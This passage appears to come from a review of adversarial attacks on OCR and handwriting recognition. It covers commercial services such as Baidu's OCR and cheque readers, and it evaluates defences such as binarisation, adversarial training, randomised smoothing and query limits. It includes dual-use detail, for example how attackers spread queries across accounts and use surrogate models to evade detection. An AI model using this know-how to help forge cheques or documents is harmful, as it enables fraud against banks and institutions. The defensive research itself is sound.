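Two studies have tested commercial services that run on the provider's own computers. The first, *What Machines See Is Not What They Get* (Xu, 2020), tested Baidu's general OCR service on 800 images of text from street signs and similar scenes, altered using two research models. The service misread 20.9% to 26.7% of the images, depending on the model and the type of attack.

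Some of these errors probably had nothing to do with the attack. The study gives no error rate for Baidu on the original images, and the study's own research models misread between 6% and 36% of the unaltered images in the same seven collections. At least one published example also mixes a change of case with a real error: Baidu read "logistic" as "ogistIC".

On Baidu's OCR service, images built to cause one particular error succeeded slightly more often than images built to cause any error, although the first task is harder. This is probably because any wrong output counted as a success. The targeted attacks changed the images more, and larger changes cause more errors of any kind.

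In *Research on Black-box Attack Algorithm by Targeting ID Card Text Recognition*, Xu, Feng and colleagues (2024) attacked Baidu's reader for Chinese identity cards, which have printed text on a coloured background. They created artificial card text, trained recognisers on it and used these as surrogates. To make the changes less dependent on one model, the attack combined gradients from resized, shifted and dimmed versions of each image. A black-and-white mask made the changes less noticeable.

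The 100% success rate on Baidu's reader reported in the abstract holds only for the largest changes. The table gives the success rates, in percent, of the masked version of the attack on Baidu's reader. For comparison, the second column shows how often the same method fooled two of the researchers' own models, each attacked through the other.

| Largest change per pixel, in grey levels out of 255 | Researchers' own models | Baidu: names | Baidu: card numbers |
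|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 93 and 98 | 1 | 2 |
| 64 | 97 and 100 | 12 | 9 |
| 80 | 100 and 100 | 45 | 44 |
| 96 | Not reported | 84 | 80 |
| 128 | Not reported | 100 | 100 |

A change of 128 levels can erase the text completely, so the result at 80 levels is more informative. An 80-level change is nearly a third of the full range and would be visible, but it wouldn't necessarily erase the text. Ordinary errors can't explain the rise from 1% or 2% to about 45%, because they would already have appeared at the smallest limit.

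The gap between the columns matters more for judging other experiments. At 48 levels, the attack fooled the researchers' own models almost every time but almost never fooled Baidu's reader. The comparison is rough, since the tests may have used different images and fields. But it fits the concern that laboratory tests overstate how often attacks transfer when the surrogate and target share training data, as the researchers' two models apparently did.

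*Do Not Overestimate Black-box Attacks*, a 2025 workshop paper on image classification, reaches a similar conclusion about attacks that query the target. It cites recent studies that reported success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries. In its own tests on cloud services, the attacks were less effective than published results suggested, which it attributes to several common mistakes in earlier experiments. The services classified pictures, so the gap may be larger or smaller for text.

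No one appears to have published success rates for attacks on a commercial OCR service since the identity-card study. Sun and colleagues attacked DeepSeek-OCR in August 2026, but they ran the model on their own computers rather than through a commercial service.

### Printing and scanning

An attack on a paper document also has to work after printing and scanning. A printer blurs small dots, and a scanner divides the page into a new grid of pixels that won't line up with the old one. Both can also change the brightness. If an image of a cheque 15 cm wide is 1,000 pixels across, each pixel is 0.15 mm wide, and an attack may depend on about a dozen of them being in exactly the right place.

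Song and Shmatikov tried to overcome this by computing a change that worked at several image sizes and made Tesseract very confident in the wrong word. They printed the result on A4 paper and scanned it at 72 dots per inch. Tesseract read one of the scanned words as "inferiority", the opposite of the printed word. The change had an L2 size of 14.3, about five times that of their digital examples, and was much easier to see. They say some printed examples worked but don't give a success rate.

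Tesseract often returns nothing when an image is too noisy, which limits how much an attacker can alter it. In a test on 500 images of words, Song and Shmatikov found that rejections became more frequent as the changes grew. Tesseract rejected one digital image with an L2 change of only 2.34, which is less than the average change in any of the 16 fonts. A printed attack must therefore be strong enough to survive scanning but weak enough for Tesseract to accept the image. A recogniser that never rejects an image would remove the second constraint, though it might output nonsense instead of the intended word.

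The identity-card study by Xu and colleagues is the main later work on physical documents. They photographed altered cards at different distances and in different light, and they report that their mask and image transformations made the attack more robust in the physical world. They list nine earlier attacks on text recognition, three of them tested on commercial models, and mark none as tested in the physical world. None of the studies discussed here put altered handwriting on paper and then scanned or photographed it.

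### Has anyone used such an attack for crime?

None of these studies reports a criminal using an adversarial example against text-recognition software. Balkanski and colleagues cite more than $1.3 billion in losses to US banks from all cheque fraud in 2018, but they don't attribute any of it to attacks like theirs.

Researchers who publish an attack have good reason to mention a real case, because it would show that the problem matters outside the laboratory. That they mention none is some evidence that no well-known case existed when they wrote, but much weaker evidence that nobody had tried. A successful attack, like an ordinary recognition error, leaves a normal-looking document and a wrong entry in a database. A bank that corrects the amount may never check the image for altered pixels, and it has little reason to publish the case if it does.

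Even if no one had used these attacks to commit a crime, that would not mean the software is robust. The attack on cheques needed licensed software and thousands of queries, and still failed on five cheques out of six. Criminals may have easier ways to commit fraud, but that could change if the attacks become easier to carry out or more reliable.

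## Defences and how well they have been tested

Most defences against adversarial examples come from research on photographs, and few researchers have tested them on handwriting. Guo and colleagues group the defences for text recognition into image preprocessing, detection of tampered text, and general methods from image classification. A service can also make its software harder to query, or check the text after recognition.

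The two 2026 studies that attacked handwriting recognition tested no defence. El Khayati and colleagues suggest adversarial training, input randomisation and denoising as future work. Tamura and colleagues call for research on defences against temporal editing, their attack on pen recordings.

### Cleaning the image

Binarisation removes most faint changes. Suppose the software turns every pixel below 128 black and the rest white, and an attacker may change each pixel by up to 8 grey levels:

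```
original value           range under attack    after binarisation
 40  (ink)                32 to  48            always black
124  (edge of a stroke)  116 to 132            black or white
130  (edge of a stroke)  122 to 138            black or white
220  (paper)             212 to 228            always white
```

Only pixels with values from 120 to 135 can change colour, which is 16 of the 256 possible values. If a letter has 100 edge pixels with values spread evenly over the whole range, the attacker can flip about six of them and can't choose which six. But binarisation helps the attacker with those six, because it turns a shift of 8 levels into a full change between black and white.

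The range is wider if the software compares each pixel with the average of its neighbours, as many programs do to cope with uneven lighting. The attacker can then lighten a pixel by 8 levels and darken its neighbours by 8, which moves the pixel almost 16 levels relative to its threshold.

The strongest evidence that binarisation works on handwriting comes from a test on digits by Schott and colleagues. Binarisation prevented much of the damage from faint changes, but it helped far less when the attacker could change 12 pixels by any amount. It does not weaken attacks such as SCAR, which flip a few chosen pixels, because a flip from pure black to pure white crosses every possible threshold.

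Denoising filters are a possible answer to such flips. A 3 × 3 median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value of the nine pixels in the block around it. In a black-and-white image, this is the colour of at least five of them. The filter removes a lone speck on blank paper, since the other eight pixels are white. It also removes a single pixel added to the edge of a straight stroke, but two adjacent ones survive:

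```
one added pixel: removed      two added pixels: kept
.  .  .  .  .  .              .  .  .  .  .  .
.  .  #  .  .  .              .  .  #  #  .  .
#  #  #  #  #  #              #  #  #  #  #  #
#  #  #  #  #  #              #  #  #  #  #  #
```

The block around the lone pixel contains four black pixels and five white ones. With two added pixels, the block around each contains five black pixels. Such pairs are a natural choice for an attacker, because Balkanski and colleagues found that the most damaging pixels tend to be neighbours.

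The filter can also damage the writing. It erases a stroke one pixel wide, and it erases a dot of 2 × 2 pixels because the block around each of the dot's pixels contains only four black pixels. In Arabic, losing a dot can turn one letter into another, so the defence could cause the kind of error it is meant to prevent. The experiments on the handwriting attacks described so far did not test such a filter.

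JPEG compression divides an image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, represents each block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern. It usually rounds the fine patterns most heavily, so faint speckle tends to disappear. Sun and colleagues designed their attack on DeepSeek-OCR to survive compression at quality 95, and the model still produced repetitive output on one demonstration page. Quality 95 is mild, so their small pilot provides little evidence about heavier compression, which would also blur thin strokes.

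All these methods have the same weakness against query attacks. The software cleans the image before it answers, so every answer reflects the cleaning. An attacker who keeps only the changes that affect the answer therefore keeps those that survive cleaning, without knowing which filter the service uses. A transfer attacker lacks this feedback, so cleaning may help more against transfer attacks. For example, OCRopus's binarisation removed almost all the changes that Song and Shmatikov had computed on Tesseract.

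### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training changes the model instead of the image. It looks for the weights w that give the lowest loss when every training image is altered in the worst way the budget allows:

```
minimise over w    average over (x, y) of    max        L( w; x + δ, y )

‖δ‖ ≤ ε
```

Here x is a training image, y is its true label, δ is the change to the image, ε is the budget and L is the loss. In practice, an attack such as PGD searches for a harmful δ, and the training step then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered image. With 40 attack steps per image, training takes roughly 40 times as much computation as usual. PGD may also miss the worst change, so this training does not guarantee robustness.

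The best evidence on defences comes from handwritten digits. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network partly on examples from their one-step attack, which reduced its error rate on such examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Its error rate on unaltered digits also fell slightly, from 0.94% to 0.84%. It still misclassified 19.6% of the examples built using an older, undefended network.

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* used PGD in training and let each pixel change by up to 0.3. The network read 98.8% of unaltered digits correctly. Its accuracy was about 89% under the strongest white-box attack in the study and over 95% under transfer attacks.

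Schott and colleagues' ordinary network read 99.1% of unaltered digits correctly, which suggests that the defence lowers accuracy by about 0.3 percentage points, although the two networks differed in other ways. The loss grows with the length of the text. If errors on separate digits are independent, a network with 99.1% accuracy reads 95.6% of five-digit amounts correctly, and one with 98.8% accuracy reads 94.1%. The second network would misread about 14,000 more of every million unaltered amounts.

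Jiang and colleagues applied adversarial training to the Chinese recogniser they had attacked with PGD, and reported a significant gain in accuracy under attack. Because they also used PGD to generate the training examples, the gain does not show that the recogniser can resist other kinds of change. Adversarial training could also reduce accuracy on unaltered images more for Chinese than for digits. The characters 未 and 末 differ only in which of two horizontal strokes is longer, and a network trained to ignore small changes might ignore that difference too.

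The most serious objection to adversarial training is that it may not protect against types of change left out of the training. Schott and colleagues found that the PGD-trained digit network withstood fewer changed pixels than an undefended one. This is probably because it had learned to threshold pixel values, which removes small changes in brightness but not flips between black and white. Square Attack also did far more damage to this type of network under an L2 limit than under the per-pixel limit used in training.

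Developers could train a network on images with flipped pixels, but the SCAR experiments did not include such a network. Training cannot realistically cover every kind of change. The survey *Generalized adversarial defense against unseen attacks* points out that adversarial perturbations do not represent all the real-world changes to a model's input. Smudges, creases and bad lighting are everyday examples.

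Kataoka, Kimura and Uchida (2023), in *Toward Defensive Letter Design*, propose changing the shapes of letters to make them harder to attack while keeping them readable. This suits fonts better than handwriting, but a form could ask people to write a zero with a slash or a seven with a bar. It is an open question whether this would make attacks harder, since the extra stroke also gives the attacker more ink to alter.

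### Reading several altered copies

Test-time augmentation leaves the model as it is. The software makes several slightly altered copies of the input, reads each one and combines the answers. Suppose an attack makes a recogniser read a handwritten 2 as a 7. The scores below are invented:

| Input | Score for 2 | Score for 7 |
|---|---|---|
| As submitted | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Rotated slightly | 0.62 | 0.33 |
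| Stretched slightly | 0.58 | 0.37 |
| Shrunk slightly | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Smoothed | 0.66 | 0.30 |
| Average | 0.52 | 0.43 |

Averaging over the copies restores the right answer because the attack was fitted to one exact input. This should work best against attacks that stop as soon as the answer changes, since they leave the input barely across the decision boundary. A stronger change might make the model misread most of the copies too.

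Yamashita and Iwana proposed this defence for pen recordings in *Test Time Augmentation as a Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Online Handwriting* (2024). According to Tamura and colleagues, they showed that attacks which add noise to the coordinates work on online handwriting, and used time-series transformations to counter them. The temporal-editing study, which Iwana co-wrote, does not test its attack against this defence. Even if the defence works against coordinate noise, it might not work against temporal editing, because that attack changes when the pen passes each point and largely preserves the drawn shape.

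In a second paper from the same year, *Improving the Robustness of Time Series Neural Networks from Adversarial Attacks*, Yamashita and Iwana turned to time warping, which speeds up some parts of a recording and slows down others. Temporal editing does something similar, so time warping looks like a more promising defence against it than rotation or scaling. The obvious experiment would be to run the attack on recognisers with and without time warping, and on one that re-spaces the points evenly.

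The evidence is more encouraging for general images. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness via Test-Time Transformation Ensembling* (2021) reports that combining transformed copies of an image consistently improved robustness against a variety of powerful attacks without retraining. Handwriting may tolerate fewer transformations than photographs, because some can turn one letter into another, as when mirroring turns a b into a d.

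A query attacker can search against the combined answer directly. If the service chooses the transformations at random, the scores vary from one query to the next, so the search takes more queries. Suppose that scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.02 and that changing one pixel lowers the score by 0.004. To measure that effect with a standard error of half its size, the attacker needs about 200 queries with the change and 200 without it. This slows the attack considerably but doesn't make the recogniser more robust. Reading five copies also takes the defender five times as much computation.

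### A guarantee from random noise

Randomised smoothing takes the idea further and can prove that no change below a certain size will alter the answer. The software adds random noise from a bell curve to many copies of the image and returns the most common answer. If that answer wins a share p of all possible noisy copies, and p is more than half, no change with an L2 smaller than R can displace it:

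```
R  =  σ · Φ⁻¹(p)
```

σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33. The guarantee holds because a small change to the image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly. The clouds before and after the change overlap so much that no answer can gain or lose many votes.

The software can't try every noisy copy, so it estimates p from a sample. If 1,000 copies all get the same answer, p is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence. If σ is 0.5, which is half the range from black to white, R is 1.23. The table shows what an R of 1.23 covers.

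| Kind of change | Largest change the guarantee covers |
|---|---|
| Full flips in a black-and-white image | 1 pixel |
| The same shift in every pixel of a 28 × 28 digit | About 11 of 255 grey levels |
| The same shift in every pixel of a 384 × 384 text line | Less than 1 grey level |

Using 100,000 copies raises R to about 1.9, which covers three flips. The simplest version of SCAR needed up to seven flips to fool a network on most digits. Covering seven flips requires an R of at least 2.65. Even with 100,000 copies, that takes noise with a standard deviation of about 0.7, or 70% of the difference between black and white. Few recognisers would give the same answer for every copy with that much noise added.

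Smoothing can guarantee that a prediction will stay the same for changes within an L2 limit, but not that the prediction is correct. If the recogniser reads a clean 1 as a 7, smoothing can guarantee that it will keep doing so. A small rotation can exceed the limit, and so fall outside the guarantee, even though the writing looks much the same.

Guarantees are also harder to obtain for longer texts. If the recogniser reads each character correctly in 98% of the noisy copies and the errors are independent, it reads a line of 36 characters perfectly in only 48% of them. Because this is less than half, the formula gives no guarantee for the line, although it would give one for each character. Voting on single characters would help, but the software would first have to align transcriptions of different lengths. None of the handwriting and OCR attacks discussed so far was tested on a smoothed recogniser.

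### Making queries less useful

Other defences protect the recognition service without changing how it reads handwriting. The simplest is to withhold confidence values. Ilyas and colleagues' attack on photographs needed more than 200 times as many queries without these values. The protection looks much weaker on handwriting, since the Pointwise attack fooled a network on nearly all lowercase letters using only the label the network chose.

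Rounding the scores is a milder defence. With two decimals, a drop from 0.814 to 0.811 is hidden because both scores round to 0.81, but a drop from 0.816 to 0.813 still shows up as a change from 0.82 to 0.81. Larger changes to the image produce larger differences in score, so rounding removes much of the feedback from attacks that probe with tiny changes and less of it from an attack that flips whole pixels.

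Rate limits slow down a long search. The successful high-confidence attacks on bank software took an average of more than 10,000 queries per cheque, so with a limit of 1,000 queries a day, a typical success would take about eleven days. But a bank that reads 50,000 cheques a day couldn't operate under such a low limit, and an attacker could spread the queries across several accounts. The limit also wouldn't affect the attack on DeepSeek-OCR, which makes at most 181 queries per page, though that attack failed its formal test.

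A service can also store a short fingerprint of each image and raise an alarm when an account submits many near-copies. An attacker's search produces near-copies, and no ordinary user would send hundreds of them. In one round of SCAR, for example, any two test images differ in exactly two pixels.

False alarms are the main difficulty. Thousands of people fill in the same tax form, and most pixels on their pages match, so the fingerprint would have to concentrate on the handwriting. A user with a poor connection may also submit the same page repeatedly. An attacker who knows about the detector can spread the queries over time and accounts, or make them less alike. Both options make the attack harder. The most useful measurement would be how much harder, but the handwriting studies described so far didn't include it.

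None of these measures stops a transfer attack, because the attacker searches on their own surrogate and submits only the finished image. El Khayati and colleagues consider transferred attacks a severe threat because running them takes almost no resources. Query limits can hinder only attackers who train their surrogate on the target's answers. Even these attackers may need only about 2,000 queries with Papernot and colleagues' method, and can then build as many examples as they like.

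Blocking queries may still be worthwhile, because attackers must then rely on transferring images made to fool another model, which is less reliable. Such images rarely fooled Baidu's identity-card reader, for example, unless the changes were large.

Tampering detection, one of the groups in Guo and colleagues' review, examines each image separately, so it could in principle also catch a transferred example. It looks for traces of editing, such as a word whose noise or compression differs from the rest of the page. Pasted words are the easiest to detect this way. A faint change spread over the whole page creates no such contrast, and a dozen flipped pixels along the edges of strokes may look like an ordinary scanning fault.

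### Checking the text afterwards

A dictionary check rejects or corrects words that don't exist. It takes little computation and catches many random errors, but an attacker can get past it by finding an error that spells another word. Balkanski and colleagues found that flipping a single pixel was enough to do this in Tesseract for about half of the short printed words they tested. A language model that uses the whole sentence can catch more errors, but not those that still make sense in the sentence.

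Numbers can't be checked against a dictionary, but some include a check digit. The last digit of a payment card number follows from the others by a fixed rule, which catches any single misread digit. An attacker would have to change at least two digits so that the number still satisfies the rule. If the digits were random, about one in ten wrong numbers would pass. The amount on a cheque has no check digit, which is one reason for writing it in both figures and words.

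Banks' cheque software compares the amount written in digits with the amount written in words, and the attack that had to fool both readings failed on most cheques. This check is strong because the two models read different parts of the cheque. Running two models on the same part would give less protection, since models often make the same mistake, as Goodfellow and colleagues found with digits.

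Requiring two readers to agree also creates work, because someone has to resolve each disagreement. If each reader misreads 2% of unaltered documents and their errors are independent, they will disagree on about 4% of them.

Human review should in principle catch every adversarial example, because by definition a person still reads it correctly, but it is difficult to decide which documents to review. Software usually selects those that the model reads with low confidence, so a careful attacker can avoid review by keeping the model's confidence high. In most of the successful cheque attacks, both models were fairly confident in the wrong amount.

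Random checks avoid this problem because the attacker can't predict them. If staff review 5% of documents at random, they have a 5% chance of catching any one attack but a 64% chance of catching at least one of 20. The bank could also review every payment above a certain sum, which would limit the loss from each undetected attack. The reviewer should read the amount before seeing the software's answer, since someone who sees "701" first may be more likely to accept it. None of the studies measured how many adversarial examples real clerks would catch.

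### Attackers who know the defence

A defence that stops existing attacks may do so only by disrupting their search. With binarisation, for example, slightly changing a pixel's value usually leaves the binarised image unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. A white-box attack that follows the gradient then fails because it has no direction to move in, even if flipping three pixels would change the model's answer. An experimenter who ran only that attack would conclude that the model was robust.

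Researchers therefore need to test a defence with an adaptive attack, which is designed to defeat that defence using knowledge of how it works. Sun and colleagues describe gradient-free attacks as the standard way to expose defences that only hide gradients. Such an attack is a useful first check, but being black-box doesn't make it adaptive. SignHunter, a black-box attack, did little damage to a trained digit network that Square Attack, also black-box, defeated almost completely within the same budget.

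Papernot and colleagues' experiments with digits show that a single test can mislead. They trained a network on one-step adversarial examples with changes of up to 0.15 per pixel, then attacked it with changes of up to 0.3. Examples computed on the network itself fooled it about 10% of the time, while examples transferred from a surrogate fooled it about 39% of the time. An attacker with full access should do at least as well as one without it, so the 10% reflected a poor attack. When they raised the training limit to 0.3, both rates fell to about 1%, though only against this one-step method.

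Other warning signs are just as easy to check for. An attack with no limit on its changes should always succeed, because it can replace one letter with another. If it doesn't, the attack itself is faulty. Accuracy should fall, or at least not rise, when the attacker gets more steps or queries.

An adaptive test has to cover the whole system, including the defence. If the defence cleans the input, the attacker should look for changes that survive the filter. If it varies at random, the attacker should target its average answer. If it uses a detector, the attacker has to fool the recogniser without triggering the detector. Among tests of commercial handwriting software, the cheque experiment comes closest to this standard, because the attack had to pass the software's own checks as well as fool its models.

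In the table, a dash means that none of the handwriting and OCR studies discussed so far included such a test.

| Defence | Tested on handwriting | Tested against black-box attacks | Tested against an adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binarisation | Digits | Yes | Partly, with pixel flips and estimated gradients |
| Median filter or other denoising | – | – | – |
| JPEG compression | No, document pages only | Yes, in a small pilot | Partly, with probes that survive compression |
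| Adversarial training | Digits and Chinese characters | Yes, on digits | Yes, on digits |
| Test-time augmentation | Pen recordings | Unclear | Unclear |
| Randomised smoothing | – | – | –, but the guarantee covers every attack within its limit |
| Hiding confidence values | Digits, letters and cheque amounts | Yes | Yes, with label-only attacks |
| Rounding confidence values | – | – | – |
| Rate limits | – | – | – |
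| Detecting similar queries | – | – | – |
| Tampering detection | – | – | – |
| Dictionary check | No, printed words only | Yes | Partly, counting only errors that form words |
| Agreement between two readings | Cheques | Yes | Yes |
| Human review | – | – | – |

Some of the gaps would be easy to fill. A median filter takes a few lines of code, and SCAR's digit and letter datasets are public. Rerunning the attack with the filter in place, and counting how many unaltered letters are misread because of the filter, would show whether the defence prevents more errors than it causes.
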